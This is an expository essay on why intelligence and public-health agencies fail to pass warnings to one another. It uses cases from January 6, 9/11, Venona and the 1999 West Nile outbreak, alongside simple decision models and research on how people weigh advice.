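The figure of 22 out of 24 probably overstates the part played by fear. By the time of the interviews, the collectors needed an explanation, and citing criticism from Congress looked better than admitting they had thought the attack impossible. Blaming Portland may itself have been reactive blame avoidance. But the remark about the high threshold dates from before the attack, as does an exchange on 24 December about a colleague who was worried about sharing information on protesters' plans to bring weapons. Fear of blame was probably a real cause, alongside inexperience and honest disbelief.

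The counterterrorism analysts used a checklist of eight signs that a protest might turn violent. In September 2020 they found five of them fully or partly present in Portland, and the office published the result for its partners. For 6 January they found seven, but the office only briefed its own leaders and the department's deputy secretary on the result that morning. The official who commissioned the analysis said that two days was too little time to publish it. The same analysts later took three days to draft and publish a similar assessment for the presidential inauguration.

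By the same-evidence test, the department's boundary seems to have mattered here, because the analysis reached officials inside it and nobody outside. Rivalry does not explain this, since the collectors feared Congress and their own managers, and nothing suggests they wanted to keep anything from a competitor. An agency afraid of criticism may withhold information from everyone, not just from the rivals it might single out when competing for credit.

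The office did email local partners information about threats at least five times, though three of those emails only passed on an FBI report. Its acting head testified in March 2021 that it had also issued more than 15 general warnings that domestic extremists posed a heightened threat. There is no evidence that anyone wrote these warnings to protect the office from blame, but they could be used that way afterwards. They were of little use to police planning for a particular afternoon, and the inspector general found no evidence that the collectors took them into account either.

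### The FBI and the other agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Capitol Attack* (2023) that all ten federal bodies it examined had identified potential threats of violence before the attack on the Capitol. Seven of them had written a total of 27 reports about these threats.

The FBI did not follow its own rules for handling tips. Between 20 November and 20 January, the social network Parler sent the FBI's San Antonio office 45 emails about possible terrorist threats. The FBI told GAO it had recorded information from nine of them but did not explain what happened to the other 36. Its counterterrorism staff said they had found most of Parler's information not credible, but the rules required them to log it anyway. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI issued several requests for intelligence after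 the election but none specific to the certification on 6 January.

Fear of blame might explain some of this, but GAO pointed to a lack of checks on whether staff followed the rules. The FBI also shared a good deal of information. On 5 January, for example, it sent DHS and the Capitol Police two reports about people planning violence against police officers and members of Congress.

Several agencies assumed that somebody else was passing on the warnings. DHS intelligence officials told GAO that they considered sending the Capitol Police a report drafted on 5 January, apparently the one that came out on the 8th. They decided against it partly because they believed the police were getting the information elsewhere. Four bodies share responsibility for security at the Capitol through the Capitol Police Board, and officials from three of them said that keeping the board informed was the job of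 the fourth, the Capitol Police.

These may have been honest mistakes, but an official who wanted to avoid blame might have said the same. Either way, the arrangement weakens the incentive to act. If three agencies receive the same warning and expect to split the 60 units of blame equally, each expects 0.10 × 20 = 2 units of blame from doing nothing, compared with 9 from acting alone.

Another warning might not have changed the outcome. On 3 January the Capitol Police's own intelligence staff wrote that protesters might target Congress, not just counter-protesters. Their later assessments left this out, and they did not send the original to officers below sergeant. Staff at the DHS intelligence office disagreed about whether a report from their office would have made a difference.

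After the January 6 attack, the agencies blamed one another, according to Just Security's *FBI, DHS Failed to Take Jan. 6 Threats Seriously, Senate Report Says*. By then, most had some evidence that they had warned somebody and some reason to think another agency was at fault.

Fear of blame can also discourage agencies from sharing information once a disaster has begun and they have to respond together. Moynihan studied this problem in a 2012 paper on Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, focusing on agencies that belong to a joint network but also have reputations to protect outside it. Such an agency may hesitate to tell its partners that it is running out of boats or staff, because its call for help could later be used as evidence that it failed.

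### Does avoiding blame work?

Some attempts to avoid blame fail. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times* (Hood, Jennings and colleagues, 2007) examines two scandals over examinations for British school-leavers. In Scotland in 2000, results were missing or incomplete for nearly 17,000 candidates. In England in 2002, exam boards lowered some candidates' grades by moving the grade boundaries. The researchers expected ministers to retreat in stages, first denying the problem, then admitting it but denying responsibility, and finally admitting both. They scored the level of blame in six newspapers each day for about 100 days and tested whether it changed on the day after a minister responded.

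The ministers followed the expected stages only loosely. In Scotland, nothing they did measurably changed the next day's blame. In England, two of the education minister's rebuttals increased it. Five of her responses were followed by less blame. Four of those included a remedy or an apology, sometimes alongside a denial, and the fifth was a counter-attack on the head of the exam regulator, whom she had dismissed the day before. Her resignation had no measurable effect.

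Delegation did not protect the ministers much either. The head of Scotland's exam authority resigned on the third day, and the ministers then had nobody prominent left to dismiss. The dismissed English regulator accused the minister of interfering, which started another round of blame. The study covered only two cases, both about exams, and measured newspaper coverage rather than public opinion.

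According to PoliSciData's summary, experiments by David Miller and Andrew Reeves also suggest that people think better of political leaders who accept responsibility in a crisis than of those who deflect it.

Officials may still try to avoid blame despite such findings, because they do not know the research or because they panic. If excuses do not work after a disaster, a cautious official has more reason to prepare beforehand, for instance by making sure that no warning reaches them in writing.

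It is harder to show how often officials do this. Hinterleitner and Sager point out that anticipatory blame avoidance is difficult to observe and, when it succeeds, may leave no scandal to study. A complicated chain of approvals may protect officials even if somebody set it up for another reason. *On credit and blame* (2017) argues more broadly that researchers often invoke both motives without clearly explaining either. An investigator who finds an unanswered warning should therefore look for signs of fear from before the disaster, such as in the collectors' messages, rather than infer fear from the silence.

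Blame can also do some good. Hood argued in *The Blame Game* that disputes over who is at fault can establish who is responsible for what. In the worked example, B's officials act only because they expect to answer for a written warning. The criticism over Portland was also justified, because the office should not have been compiling intelligence on journalists. The criticism concerned a small share of the reports, but the collectors became wary of reporting almost anything. Their managers might have prevented this by making it equally clear that missing a real threat would count against them, although too much emphasis on missed threats could have led them to report everything again.

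## Secrecy rules and the need to know

Secrecy rules may forbid officials to share a warning even when they want to and have no fear of blame for it. Most of the American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, still described that order as the source of the rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*.

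### How a secret warning moves

Before classifying information, an authorised official must decide that its unauthorised disclosure could damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Information is marked "Confidential" if disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "Top Secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Anyone who quotes or summarises classified information in a new document has to copy its marking, so a warning usually has the same classification as the evidence behind it. The government continues to classify new material. For example, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered classified benchmarks for advanced AI models.

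To read a secret, a person must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, which means they require that particular secret for official work. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. In practice, the people who hold a secret usually judge who needs it, and they can judge well only if they know what everyone else is working on.

Agencies can further restrict a secret by putting it in a compartment, open only to people on an approved list. The order calls one kind of compartment a special access program and lets only a few senior officials create one. Under originator control, an agency marks a document so that recipients must ask its permission before passing it on. If a document lacks that marking, an agency that receives it may now forward it to anyone in government who meets the ordinary conditions. Forwarding a document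 older than the order normally requires the originating agency's consent, even if the document is unmarked. The CIA Office of Inspector General's full *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), which criticises the CIA for failing to share information, carries the originator-control marking on its title page.

Several provisions favour sharing. Officials may not classify information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, and if they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. If only a small part of a document is secret, its writers should put that part in a separate addendum where they can, so that the rest can be shared freely. When a threat to life is imminent, an agency head or a delegate may disclose secrets, even those under originator control, to people who would not normally qualify to receive them.

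Officials who think information should not be classified can also challenge its classification, but the process is too slow for urgent warnings. The final appeal short of the president is to a panel that also hears requests to declassify old records. ISOO reported that more than 1,200 cases were waiting there, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

### What the rules do to a warning

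In the worked example, suppose A's warning needs approval from a supervisor, the agency that supplied a key intercept, and a lawyer. If each has a 60% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 22%. That reduces the warning's value to the public from 50 units to about 11. For the warning to get through nine times in ten, each would have to agree about 97% of the time.

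This assumes that they decide independently. If all three apply the same test to the same facts, they will tend to agree, and the chance will be closer to 60%. But an unanswered email has the same effect as a refusal if the disaster happens before anyone replies.

A's staff can improve their chances by cutting out the most secret parts, but the warning then arrives without its evidence. B's officials start from a 1% chance of disaster, or odds of 1 to 99. A's full file would raise the chance to 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which multiplies the odds by 11. Suppose the shortened version justifies multiplying them by only 4. The chance is then just under 4% and the expected loss about 39, so B does not spend the 50. To justify spending it, the message would have had to multiply the odds by a little more than 5. B's officials have not discounted the warning, because they gave it as much weight as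 the shortened version justified.

A warning can also reach someone who is not free to repeat it. One of B's officers might work at A's headquarters and read the whole file, but need A's permission to share any of it with B. B's other officials still put the chance at 1%. They may be worse off than if they had no officer there, because A's staff may assume that B already knows.

### What the CIA knew about two of the hijackers

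All three happened before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East and learned that several men, including a "Nawaf" and a "Khalid", planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur in early January. It reported this to both the CIA and the FBI. The CIA identified "Khalid" as Khalid al Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a visa for repeated visits to the United States. "Nawaf" was Nawaf al Hazmi, and in March 2000 the CIA learned that he had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody asked the NSA to search its own database, where it could have found his surname.

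The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004) reports that on the morning of 5 January 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Osama bin Laden unit drafted a message to FBI headquarters and the New York office. The message reported Mihdhar's visa and his stated destination, New York. At about 4 p.m. a CIA officer added a note asking the agent to hold off for now, on the authority of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later the same officer cabled CIA stations that the travel documents had gone to the FBI. In mid-January the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask, "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way." Investigators found no reply, and the message never went out.

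According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. The Justice Department's inspector general could not establish a reason because everyone involved said they remembered nothing about the draft.

Somebody chose to hold the message back; no secrecy law prevented its release. The unit sent out more than 1,000 messages of this type between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI. But a rule allowed only supervisors to release such messages, so the agent could not tell his own employer what he had read. One of the supervisors, a second deputy chief, had come from the FBI and had opened the draft within two hours. He left the unit that month and later did not remember the draft either.

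The FBI did hear about the meeting in Malaysia. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters described it to one FBI supervisor that night and to another the next morning. He then emailed colleagues an account of exactly what he had told them, in case the FBI complained later. He had read about the visa, but the email does not mention it. So the supervisors learned about suspicious men in Malaysia but not about the visa, which made the men an urgent matter for the FBI.

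The CIA had evidence about the two men in its own files in early 2000 and did not act on it. By the same-evidence test, this counts against both secrecy and rivalry as the main reason that nothing happened then. From January to March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. CIA staff could have asked the State Department to put both on its watchlist, and in December 1999 the Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office of its duty to do this, but nobody did so until August 2001. The CIA's inspector general blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and bad management.

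The FBI might still have made better use of it. In 2000 Hazmi and Mihdhar rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant. The informant's handler later said he had heard their first names and asked for their surnames, but had not followed up when he didn't get them. If the draft message had gone out in January, he might have recognized the names "Nawaf and Khalid".

In January 2001 the CIA showed photographs of a meeting in Kuala Lumpur to a source it shared with the FBI. The source identified one man as Khallad, whom the FBI was seeking for planning the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* three months earlier. CIA leaders later testified that the FBI had known of the identification from the start, but the 9/11 Commission concluded that it had not. The FBI officer assigned to the source did not speak his languages, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The FBI received the reports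 the CIA sent to other agencies, but the identification appeared only in the CIA's more detailed internal cables. The Commission presented this as a failure between people who got on well. The man in the photograph was actually Hazmi, but the mistaken identification would still have given the FBI a reason to ask about everyone at the meeting.

### The wall

The "wall" was the separation between the FBI's intelligence investigations and its criminal ones. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a special court can authorise secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. To keep prosecutors from using this surveillance to get around the ordinary requirement, the Justice Department adopted procedures in 1995 that controlled what intelligence investigators could share with them. Many FBI staff came to believe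 the procedures were much stricter than they were. The NSA began marking all its reports on bin Laden with a warning not to show them to criminal investigators without permission.

On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst took three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to New York and showed them to the agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked who the men were and why anyone had taken the pictures. She knew Mihdhar's name, and she had found NSA reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. She did not tell them about the reports because a marking on them restricted sharing, although it did not forbid her to ask for permission.

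A CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles but mentioned neither. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would speak up if he knew anything. Even if the CIA analyst lacked the authority to answer, he could have told the agents that there was information worth requesting from his superiors. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

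A second FBI analyst, on loan to the CIA, was rereading the old cables in her free time at a colleague's request. On 21 August she found the report of Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. The next day the immigration service told the two analysts that Mihdhar was probably in the country, and on 24 August Hazmi and Mihdhar went on the watchlist. The first analyst telephoned an agent in New York to give early notice, but the written request for a search did not go out until 28 August. Although no rule required it, she labelled the request "Routine", which gave New York 30 days to respond.

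One of the *Cole* agents asked to join the search. The analyst told him that the wall barred criminal investigators like him from taking part and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. After consulting the FBI's lawyers, she told him that only intelligence agents could join. He replied that "someday someone will die".

According to the 9/11 Commission, the FBI analyst had misunderstood the rules. Investigators wanted Mihdhar because of his possible connection to the *Cole*, so the agent could have looked for him under the open criminal case. The NSA had also approved passing its information to the agent. The information about Mihdhar's visa and his flight to Los Angeles came from CIA reporting abroad, so the law on domestic surveillance gave no reason to withhold it from the agent. The search went instead to another agent, working alone, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.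 On 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help.

The law therefore caused little of the damage directly. It restricted how the FBI could obtain and use some surveillance, but FBI staff applied the restriction to things it did not cover. The law still contributed to this mistake, because when rules are complicated and carry penalties, careful people tend to follow the strictest version they have heard. Officials can lose their careers for wrongly sharing a secret, whereas wrongly withholding one usually just causes a delay.

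The Commission thought the FBI might have found both men, who were using their real names, if it had assigned more people, taken a different approach and been lucky. Some FBI witnesses said that even if agents had found the men, they could only have followed them onto the planes. The Commission disagreed, saying the FBI could have held them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case.

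### Venona and secrecy as regulation

Venona was the US Army's project to decrypt messages that Soviet spies in the United States exchanged with Moscow in the 1940s. The codebreakers started in 1943 and broke their first message in December 1946. From 1948 they passed their results to the FBI, where J. Edgar Hoover kept most of them in his vault. The CIA did not hear of the project until 1952.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York told this story in the *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a federal commission on secrecy. He argued that secrecy is a form of regulation that controls what people may know rather than how they behave. People can object to ordinary regulations because governments publish them, but they do not know what the government is keeping secret, so they cannot object to it. This applies to officials too, since B's staff cannot request a file they have never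 heard of.

Moynihan also described government as a market in which organisations keep their secrets until somebody offers something in return, often another secret. Sales's theory of hoarding later made a similar comparison. Moynihan thought government had far too many secrets. In 1995, officials made almost 400,000 decisions to mark information Top Secret, and he doubted that all of it could cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed. However, about 95% of those decisions applied an existing secret's marking to a new document, so there were far fewer new secrets than the total suggests.

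Officials may also neglect information because it is not secret. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they were unlikely to turn against Fidel Castro. American agencies received the results. The next year the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to start a revolt, but none came. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if somebody had classified it. That is only a guess, but it suggests that when an agency removes the secrets from a warning to share it more widely, readers may take the warning less seriously, even apart from the missing evidence.

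It is unclear how much about Venona the Army and the FBI withheld from the White House. Moynihan wrote that nobody told President Truman about it. The CIA's official history, *Venona* (1996), edited by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, reports no definitive evidence that anyone did, but allows that Truman might have heard about the project without grasping its significance. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Moynihan's later book on secrecy, says that some of the information did reach Truman.

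In May 1946, before the codebreakers had read any messages, Hoover sent one of Truman's confidants a warning about a Soviet spy ring. He named fourteen alleged members, citing what he called a reliable source. Some of the names were right, but the first was Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which was absurd enough to discredit the rest. The decrypts could later have helped the president tell the real suspects from the others.

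Moscow learned about Venona several years before the CIA did. William Weisband, an American cipher clerk, told the Soviets about it in 1948, and from 1949 the Soviet spy Kim Philby received summaries as the British liaison officer in Washington. But the Americans did not discover Weisband until 1950. Benson and Warner judged that continued secrecy was "not illogical" during the Korean War, even if Moscow already knew.

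The Army and the FBI also had reason to exclude the CIA in particular, because the decrypts showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated the Office of Strategic Services, which many people regarded as the CIA's wartime predecessor. This history made the CIA risky to tell, but it also meant that the CIA badly needed the warning. Telling two or three carefully vetted CIA officers might have been a reasonable compromise.

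*D.C. Confidential* (2016), a review of Moynihan's argument, objects that he never shows that secrecy caused the Cold War disasters attributed to it. The objection seems fair in the case of the CIA's exclusion from Venona. Moynihan did not identify a spy whom the CIA would have caught sooner if it had been included, though it is easy to imagine one. The official history describes Venona as a cooperative achievement of the codebreakers, the FBI, the CIA and the British, and that description is true of the project's later years.

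### Rule or excuse?

In both Moynihan's market and Sales's trade secrets, agencies use secrecy for other ends, but secrecy rules can also stop a warning when nobody has another motive for stopping it. The argument in August 2001 is good evidence of this. The analyst and the *Cole* agent both worked for the FBI and wanted Mihdhar found, and the analyst had nothing to gain by keeping the agent out. She thought she was obeying a court. If somebody had explained the rules to her correctly, the agent would probably have joined the search.

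Venona looks more like a case of agencies using secrecy to shut another agency out. The Army and the FBI decided who needed to know, so the rule did not force them to exclude the CIA. They chose based on whom they trusted, and possibly whom they competed with. The rule let them exclude the CIA without giving a reason, and the CIA could not complain about a project it knew nothing about. Without secrecy rules, an agency that wanted to keep information from a rival would at least have to refuse openly.

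The January 2000 message could belong to either group. A deputy chief might have held it to protect a source, to keep the FBI out of a CIA operation, or because the draft needed work. The surviving evidence does not strongly favour any of these explanations. An investigator in a similar case could check whether anyone asked for permission to share. If someone asked and officials cited a particular risk when they refused, the rule probably mattered. If nobody asked, ignorance of the rules or some other motive is more likely.

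### The case for secrecy

Keeping a secret can save more lives than sharing a warning. An informant may die if his information spreads, and an enemy who learns that somebody is reading his messages will change his codes, as the Soviet Union did. Larry Combest, the vice chairman of Moynihan's commission, argued in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that the government's moral obligation to protect informants is at least as strong as the case for openness. Protecting informants also makes future warnings possible, because people who expect to be exposed will stop talking.

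Suppose that A's source will provide future warnings worth 2,000 units, and that each person who sees the evidence adds a 0.1% chance of exposing the source. Each reader adds an expected loss of 2 units. Since the warning is worth 50, A can show the evidence to up to 25 people before the risk outweighs the benefit. If the source were easier to expose, A might be able to show only five. The need-to-know rule is based on this reasoning, which favours telling a few people who can act over telling everybody or nobody.

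Three large leaks showed the risk of giving many people access to secrets. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables that Manning had downloaded from a shared military network. The State Department then cut that network off from its cable database. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had helped run the NSA's computer systems, gave journalists a large collection of documents about its surveillance, and the NSA tightened its control over system administrators. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Air National Guard who maintained computer networks, for posting secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. After the leak, the Pentagon shortened the distribution lists for some of its briefings.

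All three had clearances and took large amounts of material that they did not need for their work. Their leaks are a good argument for enforcing the need to know on shared networks, but a weaker one against sending a particular warning to a particular official, because none of the leaks began that way. Philby is a better example of the danger of sending secrets to a chosen official, since he received his summaries through an approved channel.

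Shorter lists still have a drawback, because some of the people who lose access would have recognised a warning that its first readers missed. The limit of 25 readers works only if A's staff choose the right people. In early 2000 more than 50 people read the CIA's cables about Hazmi and Mihdhar, but not the FBI agent whose informant would soon be the two men's landlord.

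## Judging the source: when doubt about a rival is reasonable

Even when secrecy rules allow an agency to share a whole file, the officials who receive it have to decide how far to believe it. They can seldom repeat the work behind a warning, so they also judge the agency that sent it. They may doubt its competence, thinking that its analysts are honest but often wrong, or its motives, thinking that it would have raised the alarm whatever they had found. More data from the same agency may settle a doubt about competence, but an official who suspects its motives will suspect the new data too, unless somebody else can check them.

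Neither doubt is unfair in itself, because the sender's record and interests are part of the evidence.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the sender knows more, the receiver makes the decision, and the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies.

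Suppose agency A knows how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 100, and agency B, before hearing from A, thinks every value equally likely. B's officials want to spend an amount equal to the seriousness of the threat, but A's officials always want them to spend 10 more. If B's officials believed exact figures, A's officials would report a threat of 40 as 50. B's officials would learn to subtract 10, A's officials would add another 10, and soon B's officials could learn nothing from the figures.

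B's officials can still believe A's if A's use only two rough messages, though. Suppose A's officials say "low" for threats below 30 and "high" for the rest. B's officials then spend the middle of each range, which is 15 for a low threat and 65 for a high one. If the threat is really 20, A's officials want B to spend 30. Saying "high" would get them 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

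The number of useful messages depends on how far apart the two agencies' interests are. If A's officials wanted only 5 more than B's, they could credibly distinguish three ranges. If they wanted 25 more, B would learn nothing from their messages, because they would say "high" every time. Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver generally does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, complete honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and messages are worthless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

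Rival agencies are usually somewhere in between. They may compete for influence, as Sales argued, but both would normally prefer to avoid the disaster. Their warnings often combine cheap talk with evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot lie about. For example, A's officials might show B a satellite photograph but ask B to take their word about an informant. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats models of these two kinds of communication as ends of a continuum.

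### What suspicion does to an alarm

In the worked example, B's officials start from a 1% chance of disaster. Suppose A's alarm sounds 99% of the time when a threat is real and 9% of the time when it is not. Out of 10,000 possible threats, 100 are real and set off 99 alarms, while the other 9,900 set off 891. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the total, 99 ÷ 990, or 10%. The expected loss is then 100, so B should spend the 50.

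Now suppose B's officials think there is an even chance that A would sound the alarm regardless. They then expect 99.5 true alarms and about 5,396 false ones, so the chance that this one is true is about 1.8%. The expected loss is 18, so they do nothing. If an even chance is a fair estimate of A's honesty, they have not discounted the warning.

Doubts about competence can have the same result, but it depends on the kind of mistake that B's officials expect:

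| What B's officials believe about A | Chance that an alarm is true | Expected loss | Do they spend 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with the error rates above | 10% | 100 | Yes |
| Honest, but misses 40% of real threats | 6.3% | 63 | Yes |
| Honest, but sounds a false alarm 20% of the time | 4.8% | 48 | No |
| Even chance of sounding the alarm regardless | 1.8% | 18 | No |

An agency that misses many threats can therefore still deserve belief when it raises an alarm. B's officials would be wrong to dismiss A's warning over A's failure to predict the last disaster, because A's false alarms matter more.

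A little suspicion of A's motives is enough to change the decision. B's officials stop spending once they think there is more than about an 11% chance that A would issue a warning regardless. Many officials would probably suspect a rival at least that much just before the annual budget.

Even so, a warning that is too doubtful to act on may be worth checking. Suppose B has its own test, with the same error rates as A's and no tendency to make the same mistakes. A second alarm would raise the chance of a threat from 1.8% to about 17%, enough to justify spending the 50. Most of the time the test would find nothing, and B wouldn't spend the 50. Averaged over both results, the test saves B about 12 units, so B's officials should run it if it costs less than that, even if they are suspicious of A's warning.

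### Do people discount too much?

Psychologists have measured how far people follow advice by asking them for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that they close. It is 0 if they ignore the adviser and 1 if they adopt the adviser's figure.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported four studies, three on how people weighted advice and one on what they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed a view of an adviser quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. In the first study, 25 Israeli students estimated the dates of historical events. The average weight of advice was 0.29, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues,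 2022).

In a follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students to estimate 15 dates, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and offered a small bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students who were about as accurate. On average, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have been 0.44. The better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. In a second experiment, well-informed people also gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own estimate.

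Yaniv attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, recipients should cling to their own view when an agency removes the evidence from a warning to protect secrets. The students' stubbornness also did little harm to their accuracy. Advice reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and giving it more weight would have improved their accuracy by only a further 3–6%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

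An agency may lose more, because its officials often have to choose between acting and not acting. Bailey and colleagues combined 129 sets of data covering 17,296 people and found that, on average, people moved 0.39 of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. This weight was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. If B's officials start at 1% and A tells them 10%, a weight of 0.39 takes them to 4.5%, and they don't spend the 50. A weight of 0.48 takes them to 5.3%, and they do. If A's estimate already takes account of everything B knows, B's officials should move all the way to 10%.

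None of these students had reason to see their adviser as a rival. So an investigator who finds that B's officials moved only a third of the way towards A's estimate cannot attribute all of the gap to rivalry, because the officials might have treated a stranger's estimate the same way.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* questions whether the habit of discounting advice is a mistake. People in the experiments would have earned more by taking more advice, but outside the laboratory too much trust can do serious harm. This is a fair defence of caution as a general habit, but it is less convincing as a defence of an official who has a particular file and the time to read it.

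In experiments, people judged criticism partly by the critic's group. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, had Australians read comments about Australia from a fellow Australian or a foreigner. They tolerated criticism from the Australian much better, and university students showed the same pattern. In a later study, described in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), the critic called Australians racist and uncultured. Only 5% of readers strongly disagreed when the critic was Australian, but half did when the critic was English. Foreign critics who had lived in Australia for years met just as much resistance, which suggests that readers doubted the critics' motives rather than their knowledge.

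The effect is real but probably smaller than those percentages suggest. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, noted that most of the early studies had too few participants. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, registered their predictions in advance and tested 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Participants read comments describing people from their own country as difficult to work with. They rated the same comments as less constructive and more threatening when a foreigner had supposedly written them, and gave up some of their own lottery tickets to deny the foreigner a bonus. The standardised effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.32, and psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small. Canadians and Japanese reacted the same way when outsiders criticised countries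 other than their own, so loyalty to one's own group cannot fully explain the effect.

A warning from agency A to its rival B often implies criticism, because it suggests that B's staff have missed something. If the experiments carry over, B's staff will look for a hostile motive, and A may do better to send the warning through someone they regard as one of their own.

Engineers call a team's neglect of outside ideas the "not invented here" syndrome. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for it in 50 project groups at one American company's research laboratory. The laboratory's 345 professionals recorded whom they had talked to about work on one random day a week for 15 weeks. Managers rated each project on a seven-point scale. Groups whose members had spent an average of 18 months to five years on the project scored between 4.8 and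 4.9, but those with five years or more averaged 4.07. Among groups averaging at least two and a half years, those with longer service also talked less to professionals outside the company.

Katz and Allen studied a single laboratory, and they counted conversations rather than how often teams rejected outside ideas. The long-serving teams may have talked to outsiders less because their projects were winding down. But if settled teams do lose touch with outsiders, an agency might miss a rival's warning without ever judging its source, because nobody there talks to the people who have it.

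All this evidence concerns individuals or small teams, mostly with little at stake. Agencies can employ specialists to examine a warning, and they deal with the same senders for years, so they could do better than students guessing dates. They could also do worse, since those specialists may be the people the warning criticises.

### The birds in the Bronx

In August 1999 a doctor in Queens reported two unusual cases of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, to New York City's health department, which then found more cases nearby. On 3 September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, attributed the cases to St Louis encephalitis, a mosquito-borne virus already known in the United States. The city began spraying against mosquitoes.

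Crows had been dying around the city too, and then birds began to die at the Bronx Zoo. Tracey McNamara, a veterinarian and the zoo's head of pathology, found inflammation in their brains. St Louis encephalitis rarely makes birds ill. Another American virus, eastern equine encephalitis, kills birds, but it is especially deadly to emus, and the zoo's emus were healthy. McNamara suspected that one disease was killing both the birds and the people. If so, the CDC's diagnosis of St Louis encephalitis was probably wrong.

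She contacted the CDC in the second week of September, but its staff did not at first treat the birds as part of the human outbreak. She sent samples to the Agriculture Department's veterinary laboratory in Iowa, which found a virus it could not identify and passed it to the CDC. She also persuaded an Army laboratory to help. In late September the CDC announced that the birds had died of a virus resembling West Nile, which nobody had ever found in the Western Hemisphere. It soon confirmed the same virus in the human patients. The outbreak caused 62 known human cases and seven deaths.

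The CDC had some reason to trust its first diagnosis. The two viruses are close relatives, and antibodies against one can react in a test for the other. The CDC's scientists were also experts on human encephalitis, and McNamara was not. But her argument depended on what kills birds, and she was the expert on that. Like B's officials, the CDC's scientists had a doubtful alarm and an easy way to check it. They could examine a tissue sample without believing her, and once they had the virus itself, they identified it within days.

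In *West Nile Virus Outbreak* (2000), GAO concluded that the time it took to connect the bird and human cases showed a need for better coordination between public health and animal health agencies. This is more cautious than the popular story that arrogant officials ignored a lone vet. The two-week delay probably did little harm, because mosquitoes spread both viruses and the city was already spraying. The same delay would have done much more harm if the disease had needed a different response.

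Rivalry explains little here, because McNamara worked for a zoo, which was not competing with the CDC, and nobody had an obvious reason to suspect her motives. The CDC might not have taken the birds seriously even if its own staff had found them, since it dealt with human disease.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Its analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, had worked on centrifuges for decades. They replied that the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well in centrifuges, and that Iraq had already used tubes of the same size to make small artillery rockets.

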